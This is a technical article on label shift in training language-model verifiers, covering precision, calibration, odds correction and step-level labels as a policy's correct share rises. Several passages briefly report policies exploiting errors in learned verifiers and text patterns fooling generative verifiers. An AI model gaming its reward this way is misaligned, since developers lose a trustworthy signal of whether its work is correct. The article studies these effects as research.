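# Label shift in verifier training as the judged policy's accuracy rises

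## Verifiers, policies and the share of correct solutions

A verifier is a machine-learning model that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a verdict or score on whether the solution is correct. The model that produced the solution is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, or the generator or solver. Both are usually large language models, and sometimes one model does both jobs. Verifiers are useful because they work without an answer key, which most questions people ask language models don't have.

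As a policy improves with training, a larger share of the solutions that reach the verifier are correct, so the verifier receives a different mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the one in its training data. Statisticians call the simplest form of this change label shift, in which the proportions of the two classes change but the distribution of solutions within each class stays the same.

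The word "verifier" is also used more broadly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes symbolic tools such as compilers, unit tests and proof checkers, alongside learned models and hybrids of the two. One of these symbolic tools, the answer checker, supplies the labels for training learned verifiers. It extracts the final answer from a solution, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key (Gupta and Joshi, *Checking the Checkers*, 2026). For computer code, a set of tests replaces the key. Answer checkers also make mistakes (a crude one will reject 0.5 when the key has 1/2), but they have access to the key, which the learned verifier lacks.

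### How developers train a verifier

The basic three-step recipe for training a verifier comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that the team hired people to write.

1. Fine-tune a policy for two passes over the 7,500 training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions from it for each problem, and label a solution correct if it reaches the key's final answer. That makes roughly 750,000 labelled solutions.
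3. Train a second model for one pass over these, so that, given a problem and a solution, it outputs the probability that the solution is correct.

Cobbe and colleagues stopped training the policy after two passes over the training data because its solutions became less varied after that, and a verifier needs varied solutions to learn from. They acknowledged a flaw in their labels, which count a solution as correct if it reaches the right number, even by bad reasoning.

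Recent versions keep the sampling and labelling but change the last step. For *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled eight solutions per question and discarded questions whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. A language model then wrote a check of each remaining solution, running Python where a calculation needed it, and the team kept only the checks whose final verdict agreed with the label. They fine-tuned a verifier on 15,000 of these checks, then trained it on another 50,000 samples with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. The reward was +1 for a verdict that matched the label and −1 for any other verdict.

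That work, like most work on reasoning models, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and gives each one a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Outputs with a positive result are made more probable, and outputs with a negative result less probable.

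Small models that are good at solving problems still need separate training to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had each one judge solutions from a different model. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged 45.6% of the solutions correctly before this training, 46.0% after learning to solve, and 62.3% after learning to judge. Learning to solve made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at judging. At 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training gave similar results (68.8% and 69.5%), so the gap may close in larger models, which they did not test.

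The developer also chooses the share of correct solutions in the training set, which need not match the policy's accuracy. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues always used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, whatever the policy's accuracy.

### Scores, written checks and steps

A discriminative verifier, the older kind, reads a solution and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A generative verifier first writes out its checking in words and then gives a verdict, typically a single token such as "Yes" or "No". The probability that the model assigns to "Yes" can serve as the verifier's score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues sampled 32 written checks of each solution and averaged that probability over them.

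One of their examples illustrates, but does not prove, what the writing can add. A man cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 a month, plus two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for bundling them. The proposed solution missed the word "each", so it priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and calculated a saving of $42 instead of $34. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the bundle, found the mismatch and scored it 0.0015.

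*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), found that in direct comparisons generative verifiers usually beat discriminative ones built on the same base model, especially at picking the best of several solutions, but take more time and computation. This advantage is less reliable when a policy trains against the verifier and can find its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which simple text patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while the discriminative ones were robust.

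An outcome verifier judges a whole solution, while a process verifier judges every step and can therefore locate where the reasoning went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two on identical sets of solutions and found that step-level supervision did better at every quantity of data. Step labels are expensive, and an answer checker cannot supply them because the key holds only the final answer. Liu and colleagues add that the advantage of step-level judging is clearest in selecting among finished solutions and much less clear when the verdict is used as a training reward, where whole-solution verifiers sometimes do better.

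### What verifiers are for

A learned verifier can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, but developers often prefer to check answers against a key when one exists. DeepSeek did so for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) after observing that policies learn to exploit the errors of learned reward models during large-scale training. Mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare, so a learned verifier is more useful there. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek alternated between training a proof verifier and using it to improve the model's proofs.

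Another use is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N solutions to one problem and the verifier's top-scoring solution becomes the answer. Selection needs only a good ordering of the candidates, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. With a weak verifier, more candidates can lower accuracy. In the *AgentV-RL* experiments, accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 36.0% with 32 candidates to 31.0% with 128 when one process verifier selected the answers, but rose from 73.8% to 79.0% with the 4-billion-parameter verifier that Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that their results improved up to about 400 candidates and then declined, which they attributed to a growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

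Verifiers also work as filters. The solutions they accept go to users or into a training set for the next model, and the rest are discarded. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, evaluated this use by measuring the fraction of retained solutions that were correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a very strict filter, a proof verifier that makes eight parallel passes over each proof and accepts it only if all eight accept, on the grounds that a single pass will often miss the flaw in a hard proof.

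### Counting a verifier's errors

Suppose a verifier judges 100 solutions, of which 50 are correct and 50 are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong solutions | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

All but one of the standard measures can be computed from this table.

- The correct share, written a, is the fraction of the policy's solutions that are correct: 50 of 100, or 0.50. It describes the policy on a given set of problems and has nothing to do with the verifier.
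- The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of correct solutions that the verifier accepts: 45 of 50, or 0.90.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the fraction of wrong solutions that it rejects: 40 of 50, or 0.80.
- The precision of acceptances is the fraction of accepted solutions that are correct: 45 of 55, or 0.82. This is the quantity a filter's users care about.
- The precision of rejections is the fraction of rejected solutions that are wrong: 40 of 45, or 0.89.
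- J, or Youden's index, is TPR + TNR − 1, which comes to 0.70. It measures the power to separate correct from wrong.

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A verifier that accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 90% of the wrong ones has a TPR of 0.90 but a TNR of 0.10, so its J is 0. Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, so J is twice their figure minus one.

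Raising either TPR or TNR usually lowers the other. Suppose each pass in the eight-pass rule for proofs accepts a correct proof with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.5, independently of the other passes. All eight would accept a wrong proof only 0.4% of the time (0.5 to the eighth power), but a correct one only 66% of the time. In practice, passes by the same model tend to miss the same flaws, so the gain in TNR would be smaller.

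The remaining measure, calibration, depends on the verifier's scores, not just its verdicts. A verifier is calibrated if its scores match the frequencies of correct solutions. If it gives 20 of the 100 solutions a score of 0.8, then 16 of those 20 should be correct. The usual training loss encourages calibration. For a solution with score r, the loss is −log r if the label is "correct" and −log(1 − r) if it is "wrong". If the verifier cannot tell a group of solutions apart and 80% of them are correct, its average loss on them is −0.8 log r − 0.2 log(1 − r). Using natural logarithms, this loss is 0.69 at r = 0.5 and 0.64 at r = 0.95, and reaches its minimum of 0.50 at r = 0.8. The best score is therefore the frequency of correct solutions among such solutions *in the training data*.

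A verifier can be well calibrated without being able to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. If half of 100 solutions are correct, a verifier that gives all of them a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even though it scores correct and incorrect solutions the same.

### How far the correct share moves in one run

The share of correct solutions can change greatly within a single training run. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model with no earlier fine-tuning, on mathematics problems, with an answer checker supplying the reward. At each step the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems. At the first step 7.1% of the solutions were correct, about one for every thirteen wrong ones. The share rose to 41.3% by step 50 and levelled off between 50% and 54% after about 150 steps.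 It was 50.3% at step 460, the checkpoint they kept.

Some early solutions failed because they had no valid final answer, and the fraction of such solutions fell from 40.8% to 2.7% over the same period. Among solutions with a valid final answer, the correct share still rose from about 12% to about 52%, so most of the change came from getting the answer right.

The share of correct solutions also depends on the problems. The same finished policy was right 84.4% of the time on the 500 competition problems of the MATH-500 benchmark and 19.3% of the time on problems from the AIME, a much harder American high-school contest. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a far larger model, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME during training.

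A policy that is already accurate has less room to improve, but its errors can change just as much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a GRPO run that started from Qwen3-4B, the fine-tuned counterpart of the base model, and was evaluated with one answer to each GSM8K test problem. Accuracy rose from 81.7% before training to 93.0% after 50 steps and 94.85% after 250, so the share of wrong answers fell from about 18% to about 5%.

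Chen and colleagues trained a verifier alongside a policy and found that the labels were mostly "incorrect" early in training and mostly "correct" later. They put equal numbers of each label into every batch, because a verifier trained on a lopsided batch can get most of the reward by always giving the same verdict. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also trained the two together, saw the same shift, and gave the rarer label more weight in the loss.

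Often, though, a verifier's training ends before the policy stops improving. Let a<sub>S</sub> be the share of correct solutions in the verifier's training data (the source) and a<sub>T</sub> the share where the verifier is used (the target). If a developer had sampled solutions at the first step of the Qwen3-4B-Base run and trained a verifier on them without rebalancing them, a<sub>S</sub> would have been 0.07. By step 460, the same verifier would face a<sub>T</sub> = 0.50. How does this shift affect the verifier, and how much of the damage can its developer undo without retraining it?

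## What label shift means when the label is correctness

The answer depends on what else changed while the correct share rose. Write x for a problem, s for a solution to it and c for correctness, with c = 1 for a correct solution and c = 0 for a wrong one. The verifier's training data follow one joint distribution of these variables, and the solutions it later judges follow another. There are two ways to split a joint distribution into factors:

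p(x, s, c) = p(c) × p(x, s | c)

p(x, s, c) = p(x, s) × p(c | x, s)

The first formula describes drawing a class, correct or wrong, and then a solution from that class. The second describes drawing a problem and a solution, and then determining whether the solution is correct. The standard names for shifts indicate which factor changes.

- Label shift: p(c) changes and p(x, s | c) stays the same. For example, a developer trains a verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, chosen at random from each class, and then runs it on everything the same policy writes, of which 7% is correct.
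- Covariate shift: p(x, s) changes and p(c | x, s) stays the same. For example, a verifier trained on algebra problems starts receiving geometry problems. Any given geometry solution is as right or wrong as it ever was, but such solutions are now much more common.
- Concept shift: p(c | x, s) changes. For example, a verifier's training labels counted every solution with the right final number as correct, and its users now want valid reasoning too. A solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out goes from correct to wrong, although its text is the same.

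In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) study how to adapt a classifier to new, unlabeled data. They point out that this is impossible without some assumption about what the old and new data have in common. The corrections for a changed share of correct answers all rely on the label-shift assumption or a weaker version of it.

### A perfect verifier and a real one

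Whether a solution is correct depends only on the problem and the solution. The answer 51 to 17 × 3 is right whichever policy wrote it and however accurate that policy is. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) build a theory of verifier training on this idea in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They assume a perfect verifier, h*, that maps every problem and chain of reasoning steps to "yes" or "no", and they treat its outputs as the labels. Under this assumption, p(c | x, s), the probability of correctness label c given problem x and solution s, is always 0 or 1, and changing the policy doesn't affect it.

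If p(c | x, s) never changes, an improving policy causes covariate shift, and the perfect verifier is unaffected. Its TPR and TNR are both 1, so everything it accepts is correct, whether the correct share is 0.07 or 0.50. This leaves open why the share should matter.

Covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that a deterministic label always satisfies the covariate-shift condition, even when label shift also holds. It adds that label-shift methods are often the better choice in these cases, because they work with the labels, which are simpler than the inputs that covariate-shift methods use.

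A real verifier does not compute h*. It turns the problem and the solution into features, z = g(x, s), and its score depends only on z. In a neural network, z might be the list of numbers in the last layer before the score. Correct and wrong solutions can have the same features, or nearly the same. The discriminative verifier that gave 0.999 to the solution with the misread cable bill evidently had features that did not reflect the missing word "each".

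Suppose the only feature a verifier has is whether the solution ends by checking its answer against the problem. Suppose also that 60% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones do this. For 1,000 solutions the numbers are:

| Correct share | Correct solutions with the feature | Wrong solutions with the feature | Fraction correct among those with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 42 of 70 | 93 of 930 | 0.31 |
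| 0.50 | 300 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 0.86 |

A verifier trained at the first share learns to score these solutions 0.31, since that score minimizes its training loss. At the second share, the right score is 0.86. The verifier cannot tell the solutions in the group apart, so the right score depends on the group's mix of correct and wrong solutions. That mix has changed, although no individual solution has gone from wrong to correct.

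So p(c | x, s) can stay the same while p(c | z) changes. More generally, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the covariate-shift condition can fail when inputs are transformed into features, while the label-shift condition still holds. Lipton and colleagues prove that label shift carries over to the outputs of any fixed classifier. The classifier's output depends on the label only through the input, so if the inputs within each class have the same distribution as before, the outputs do too. A fixed verifier's TPR and TNR therefore stay the same under label shift.

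The distribution of a verifier's features given correctness, p(z | c), can stay the same even when p(x, s | c) changes, which helps the developer. Tachet des Combes and colleagues define generalized label shift as the condition that p(z | c) stays the same. If z is the whole input, this is ordinary label shift. If z is a constant, the condition always holds, but the features are useless. If z is the output of a perfect labelling function, the condition also always holds, because the class determines the output. A perfect verifier therefore stays accurate however the policy changes.

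The relevant assumption for real verifiers is generalized label shift. A new policy can write longer solutions or use different notation, as long as the distribution of features within the correct class and within the wrong class doesn't change. If only the accept-or-reject verdicts matter, it is enough for TPR and TNR to stay the same, but if the scores matter, their whole distribution within each class must too.

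Tachet des Combes and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the effect of the share from the effect of changed features. With two classes, the verifier's overall error rate changes by at most

2 × |a<sub>T</sub> − a<sub>S</sub>| × (the larger of 1 − TPR and 1 − TNR) + 2Δ

where TPR and TNR are the values in the training data and Δ is the larger of the changes in them. Under generalized label shift Δ is zero. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, a move from 0.07 to 0.50 gives a bound of 2 × 0.43 × 0.20, or 17 percentage points. The actual change is smaller: the error rate goes from 19.3% to 15.0%. The change in share enters the bound only after multiplication by the verifier's own error rate, so for a perfect verifier that term vanishes.

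Balcan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of verifier. A "simple" verifier has a low error rate on new solutions from the same distribution as its training data. That guarantee is of little use once the share of correct solutions changes. For example, a verifier that rejects everything has an error rate of only 7% when 7% of solutions are correct, but 50% when half are correct. A "trustable" verifier must, on most problems, accept no faulty chain of reasoning, whatever policy wrote it. On those problems its TNR is 1, so all its acceptances are correct at any share. Training such a verifier requires reference solutions known to be correct, and the proof assumes a finite set of possible reasoning steps. The guarantee covers new solutions but not a new distribution of problems.

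### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The effect of the share on a real verifier follows from Bayes' rule. For a solution with features z:

p(c = 1 | z) = p(z | c = 1) × a / p(z)

p(c = 0 | z) = p(z | c = 0) × (1 − a) / p(z)

Dividing the first line by the second removes p(z), which is hard to estimate:

p(c = 1 | z) / p(c = 0 | z) = [p(z | c = 1) / p(z | c = 0)] × [a / (1 − a)]

The left side is the posterior odds that the solution is correct. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how common these features are among correct solutions divided by how common they are among wrong ones. The second is the prior odds, which depend only on the share of solutions that are correct.

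In the example above, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. At a correct share of 0.07 the prior odds are 0.075, so the posterior odds are 0.45, a probability of 0.31. At 0.50 the prior odds are 1, so the posterior odds are 6, a probability of 0.86.

If p(z | c) is stable, the likelihood ratio is the same in training and in use, and the shift changes only the prior odds. Between these two shares the prior odds rise by a factor of 13.3, so the posterior odds of every solution rise by the same factor. This makes it possible to correct a verifier's scores without retraining it. The shift also leaves the ranking of solutions unchanged, because multiplying all the odds by the same number preserves their order.

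A perfect verifier's likelihood ratio is always infinite or zero, so no finite prior odds can change its score. If a verifier's features are unrelated to correctness, the ratio is always 1, and the best score it can give any solution is the share of solutions that are correct.

### Does correctness cause the solution?

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give an influential account of when it is reasonable to expect label shift. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. If the causes become more or less frequent, there is then no reason for p(effect | cause) to change.

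The implications for a classifier depend on whether it predicts effects or causes. Their example of predicting an effect is gene splicing. The cellular machinery that cuts and joins genetic sequences is roughly the same across species, but the sequences differ, so a model that predicts splicing from sequence faces covariate shift when it moves to a new species. Their example of predicting a cause is reading handwritten digits. The writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, so if people start writing more 7s, each 7 still looks the way it did. This is label shift, and the classifier has to combine the old p(image | digit) with the new digit frequencies through Bayes' rule. A later survey, *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), repeats the principle that we should expect conditional probabilities to stay stable only in the causal direction.

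Medical diagnosis is the standard example. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the model diagnoses pneumonia in 5% of patients. Label shift is plausible because pneumonia affects an X-ray in the same way in both months. The model was trained on data from when pneumonia was rare, so it probably underestimates the disease in doubtful cases, and the true rate may be above 5%. Covariate shift would be the wrong assumption here. If cough were the only recorded symptom, that assumption would require the probability of pneumonia given a cough to be the same during an epidemic as before it.

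Correctness does not fit this picture well, because it does not produce the solution the way pneumonia produces the shadow on an X-ray. The policy writes a solution, and the problem and solution then determine whether it is correct. The verifier's input therefore causes its label, as in gene splicing, and the causal argument implies covariate shift, with p(c | x, s) stable. This is true but of little use, since a real verifier has only z.

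One could defend the analogy with disease by pointing to an earlier cause. A policy may have chosen the right or wrong method before it writes most of its solution, and that choice could affect both the features of the text (a steady derivation, or a jump to a convenient number) and the final correctness. If training made the right method more frequent without changing how each kind of solution looks, the shift would be close to label shift.

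An epidemic makes pneumonia more common without changing how lungs respond to it. But reinforcement learning updates the same weights that choose the method and write the text, so the frequency of the cause and the mechanism change together. This violates the independence assumption of Schölkopf and colleagues, so their argument gives no reason to expect p(z | c) to be stable as a policy improves, though it may still be roughly stable in a particular run.

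Label shift can also result from how developers sample the training data, whatever the causal relation between solutions and correctness. Lipton and colleagues mention image classifiers that developers train on equal numbers of each class although the real classes are unequal. Developers of verifiers often balance correct and wrong solutions in the same way. If they choose at random within each class, and the verifier then judges the same policy that wrote the training solutions, label shift holds exactly.

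### A policy that drops wrong solutions at random

An improving policy could in principle produce pure label shift too. Imagine that whenever a policy writes a wrong solution, something discards it with probability d, regardless of its content, and the policy tries again. The correct share rises from a to

a / [a + (1 − a)(1 − d)]

With a = 0.07 and d = 0.925, the new share of correct solutions is 0.50. The remaining wrong solutions are a random sample of the old ones, so their distribution is unchanged, as is that of the correct solutions. Every verifier therefore keeps its TPR and TNR, and the odds rule holds exactly. Covariate shift also holds, because p(x, s) has changed but the correctness of each solution has not.

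Real training removes some kinds of wrong solutions faster than others. At the first step of the Qwen3-4B-Base run, about 44% of the wrong solutions had no valid final answer, compared with about 5% by step 460. Random discarding would have kept the figure at about 44%. Missing answers are among the easiest errors to catch, so a TNR measured on the early solutions would be too optimistic for the later ones.

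### Step labels that depend on the policy

A process verifier can face a different problem. Its labels may be about the policy as well as the text.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a way to label solution steps without human annotators. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a language model called the "completer" writes eight continuations from that point, and each final answer is compared with the key. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label, which the paper uses for training, is 1 if any of them does. Labels of this kind are called Monte Carlo labels because they estimate a probability by repeated random sampling.

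A label like this depends on the completer. If a completer has a 10% chance of finishing correctly from a certain step, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 57%. For a completer with a 30% chance, it is 94%, so the same step is much more likely to get a positive hard label from the second completer. Shao and colleagues compared completers with human judgments of 160 steps and found that larger completers gave better labels.

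If the verifier's target is the chance that the policy will finish correctly, the target for the same input changes as the policy improves, which is concept shift. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability of a partial solution relative to a given language model, and contrasts this with finished solutions, whose correctness is already fixed. Even a verifier that could use every detail of a partial solution would still need to know which policy was going to continue it.

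An October 2026 paper separates this effect from the verifier's other errors. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), Qiao, Zhou and colleagues consider a partial solution u and a step verifier that gives it the score r(u). Let q<sub>1</sub>(u) be the chance that the policy behind the training labels finishes u correctly, and q<sub>2</sub>(u) the same chance for the policy now in use. Then

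r(u) − q<sub>2</sub>(u) = [r(u) − q<sub>1</sub>(u)] + [q<sub>1</sub>(u) − q<sub>2</sub>(u)]

The first bracket is the verifier's error, caused by too little data or imperfect training. The second is the difference between the two policies, and more data from the first policy will not reduce it.

The formula is true by arithmetic, so the interesting question is how each part behaves. Qiao and colleagues built a step verifier on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads both images and text. They trained it on visual reasoning problems in which each partial solution came with the results of 16 continuations by models of the InternVL2.5 series. They then ran two tests:

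1. To look at the verifier's own error, they kept the policy the same. On new examples from a data set used in training, the errors centred on zero, with some spread. On a geometry data set that they had left out of training, the errors were much larger.
2. To look at the difference between policies, they had a weak model, InternVL2.5-2B, write 16 continuations from each partial solution, and used the fraction that succeeded as the true probability. The verifier's scores were now too high on average, both on a familiar data set and, by a wider margin, on an unfamiliar one.

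The result on familiar problems is the better evidence for an effect of the policy, because on unfamiliar problems the verifier's own error may also contribute. But the two familiar data sets differed, and the paper shows the bias only in a plot.

Their remedy gives the verifier 20 scoring heads. A small network gives more weight to the heads that best predict held-out data, and a second adjustment then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its observed success rate, weighted by bin size. With InternVL3-8B as the policy, average ECE over four benchmarks fell from 0.257 for a standard step verifier to 0.186 for theirs. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 0.226 to 0.158.

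Lowering the scores makes sense when the policy in use is weaker than the one that produced the labels. During a training run, the policy in use is usually the stronger one. Suppose the old policy finished a partial solution correctly in 4 of 16 attempts, and the improved policy does so in 12 of 16. A verifier that learned its labels perfectly scores the partial solution 0.25, but the improved policy's true chance of finishing it correctly is 0.75. The verifier's own error is zero and the second bracket is −0.50, so lowering the score would move it further from the true chance.

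Park and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that a step verifier's scores don't depend on the policy being judged. They used the score to decide how many solutions, up to 64, a policy should write for each problem. The verifier scored the problem alone, before the policy had written anything. The team tested six policies on the MATH-500 problems, with accuracies from 22.6% to 79.9%. With the unadjusted verifier, all six got the same average budget of about one solution per problem. After the team recalibrated the verifier on each policy's own continuations, the weakest policy got about 41 solutions per problem and the strongest about 15. The new budget raised the weakest policy's best-of-N accuracy from 22.8% to 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached with all 64 solutions.

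The calibration errors on MATH-500 also seem to be an effect of the policy, with an ECE of 0.279 for the weakest policy and 0.098 for the strongest. But on AIME problems, which were unlike the verifier's training data, ECE was highest (0.508) for the most accurate of the six policies. The verifier's error on hard problems can evidently outweigh the difference between policies. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) likewise reports that step verifiers often overestimate the chance of success. Its calibration method, based on optimal transport, worked best on verifiers that already ranked partial solutions reliably.

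There is some evidence that label shift matters when a policy improves through training. Shao and colleagues used their step verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, and also to choose the best of 256 solutions. Before the training, choosing by verifier gave 37.3% on MATH-500, against 35.1% for a majority vote among the answers. Afterwards the verifier gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. They attribute this to the original verifier no longer being good enough for the stronger policy. Out-of-date labels could be one reason, but the policy had also trained against that verifier and may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

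One solution is to renew the labels as the policy changes. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, treats the step verifier as a Q-function, which gives the expected reward from taking an action and then following a particular policy. In each round, he collected 10,000 attempts by the current policy at household tasks in a text game, trained a new step verifier on them and used it to improve the policy. A penalty kept the new policy close to the one that generated the labels, since the verifier becomes less accurate as the policy moves away. Over three rounds the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. When training against one verifier went on too long, success fell from 82% to 70% while the verifier's scores kept rising.

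Another solution is to label something that does not depend on the policy. Balcan and colleagues call a step correct if it is a legitimate inference from the problem and the steps before it, regardless of who writes the next step. Such a label stays valid when the policy changes, but the features can still shift. In the *Math-Shepherd* experiments, a verifier trained on human step labels for GPT-4's solutions did worse on the MATH problems than one trained on automatic labels. Shao and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between GPT-4's solutions and those of the open models being judged, and partly to the automatically labelled dataset being four times as large.

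## What a higher correct share does to precision, calibration and reward

Suppose label shift holds, so that a verifier keeps the same TPR and TNR while the policy improves. The effect of the correct share is then a matter of arithmetic. Take the verifier from the 100-solution example, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, and change only the share a. Of all the solutions it judges, the verifier accepts a fraction a × TPR that are correct and a fraction (1 − a) × (1 − TNR) that are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a paper on how to spend a budget of attempts, builds its analysis on the same two quantities. The precision of acceptances is the correct part divided by the total:

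precision of acceptances = a × TPR / [a × TPR + (1 − a) × (1 − TNR)]

The verifier also rejects a fraction (1 − a) × TNR that are wrong and a fraction a × (1 − TPR) that are correct, so

precision of rejections = (1 − a) × TNR / [(1 − a) × TNR + a × (1 − TPR)]

| Correct share | Fraction accepted | Precision of acceptances | Precision of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
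| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

At a share of 0.95, 1,000 solutions include 950 correct ones and 50 wrong ones. The verifier rejects 40 of the wrong solutions and 95 of the correct ones. Even with a perfect TNR, the precision of rejections would be only 50 of 145, or 0.34, because the verifier would still reject more correct solutions than wrong ones. To restore the precision of 0.89 seen at a share of 0.50 while still rejecting 40 wrong solutions, the verifier could reject only 5 of the 950 correct ones, a TPR of about 0.995.

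Whether precision rises or falls as the policy improves therefore depends on which verdict the evaluator counts as positive. In this example, precision rises from 0.66 to 0.99 if "correct" is the positive class. It falls from 0.95 to 0.30 if the developer built the verifier to find errors and counts "wrong" as positive. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for language models that judge other models' responses. If the evaluator swaps the two classes, TPR and TNR trade places, but precision becomes a different quantity, which medical statisticians call negative predictive value.

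The odds that an accepted solution is correct are the prior odds, a/(1 − a), multiplied by TPR/(1 − TNR), which is 4.5 here. The odds that a rejected solution is wrong are TNR/(1 − TPR), which is 8 here, divided by the prior odds. Once the prior odds exceed 8, which happens when a exceeds about 0.89, most of the verifier's rejections are mistakes, and accepting every solution would produce fewer errors than following the verifier.

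### Scores calibrated at the old share

The verifier's scores also become miscalibrated. Suppose they were calibrated when 50% of solutions were correct, and the policy is now right 95% of the time. The prior odds that a solution is correct have risen from 1 to 19, so the odds for a solution with any given score have also risen by a factor of 19.

| Score given | Fraction correct at a share of 0.50 | Fraction correct at a share of 0.95 |
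|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.987 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.997 |

The verifier has become underconfident. At every score, more solutions are correct than the score implies, and nearly all the solutions scored too low are correct. The error is small at the top of the scale and largest at a score of about 0.19, where 81% of solutions are now correct. A user who accepts only scores above 0.5 will reject solutions that are almost certainly correct.

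Suppose a verifier scores every solution it accepts 0.82 and every solution it rejects 0.11. When the correct share is 0.50, those scores match the fractions that are correct, so the expected calibration error is zero. When the share rises to 0.95, 98.8% of the accepted solutions and 70% of the rejected ones are correct. The average score is then 0.72, which is 0.23 below the true share, so the verifier is underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.23. If the share falls to 0.30 instead, the verifier becomes overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.10.

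If the developer balances the training data, as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues did, and the policy is already right 95% of the time, the verifier's scores will be too low from the start.

### Measures that move with the share

For the same verifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, the common measures come out as follows.

| Measure | a = 0.30 | a = 0.50 | a = 0.80 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
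| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| F1, "correct" as the positive class | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| F1, "wrong" as the positive class | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Calibration error, two scores set at 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the fraction of the positive class that the verifier identifies. F1 changes with the correct share because precision does. Collot and colleagues also object that F1 ignores true negatives, so a verifier can be bad at spotting one class and still have a high F1. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting what is expected by chance, also depends on the correct share. For this verifier, kappa falls from 0.70 at a share of 0.50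 to 0.39 at 0.95.

TPR and TNR don't change with the correct share, so balanced accuracy and J don't either. Neither does the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against the false acceptance rate (1 − TNR) as the acceptance threshold varies. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it doesn't depend on how many solutions are in each class. The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on the correct share.

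The ranking of several solutions to one problem also stays the same as long as the likelihood ratios don't change, so a best-of-N system picks the same solution from a given set of candidates before and after the shift.

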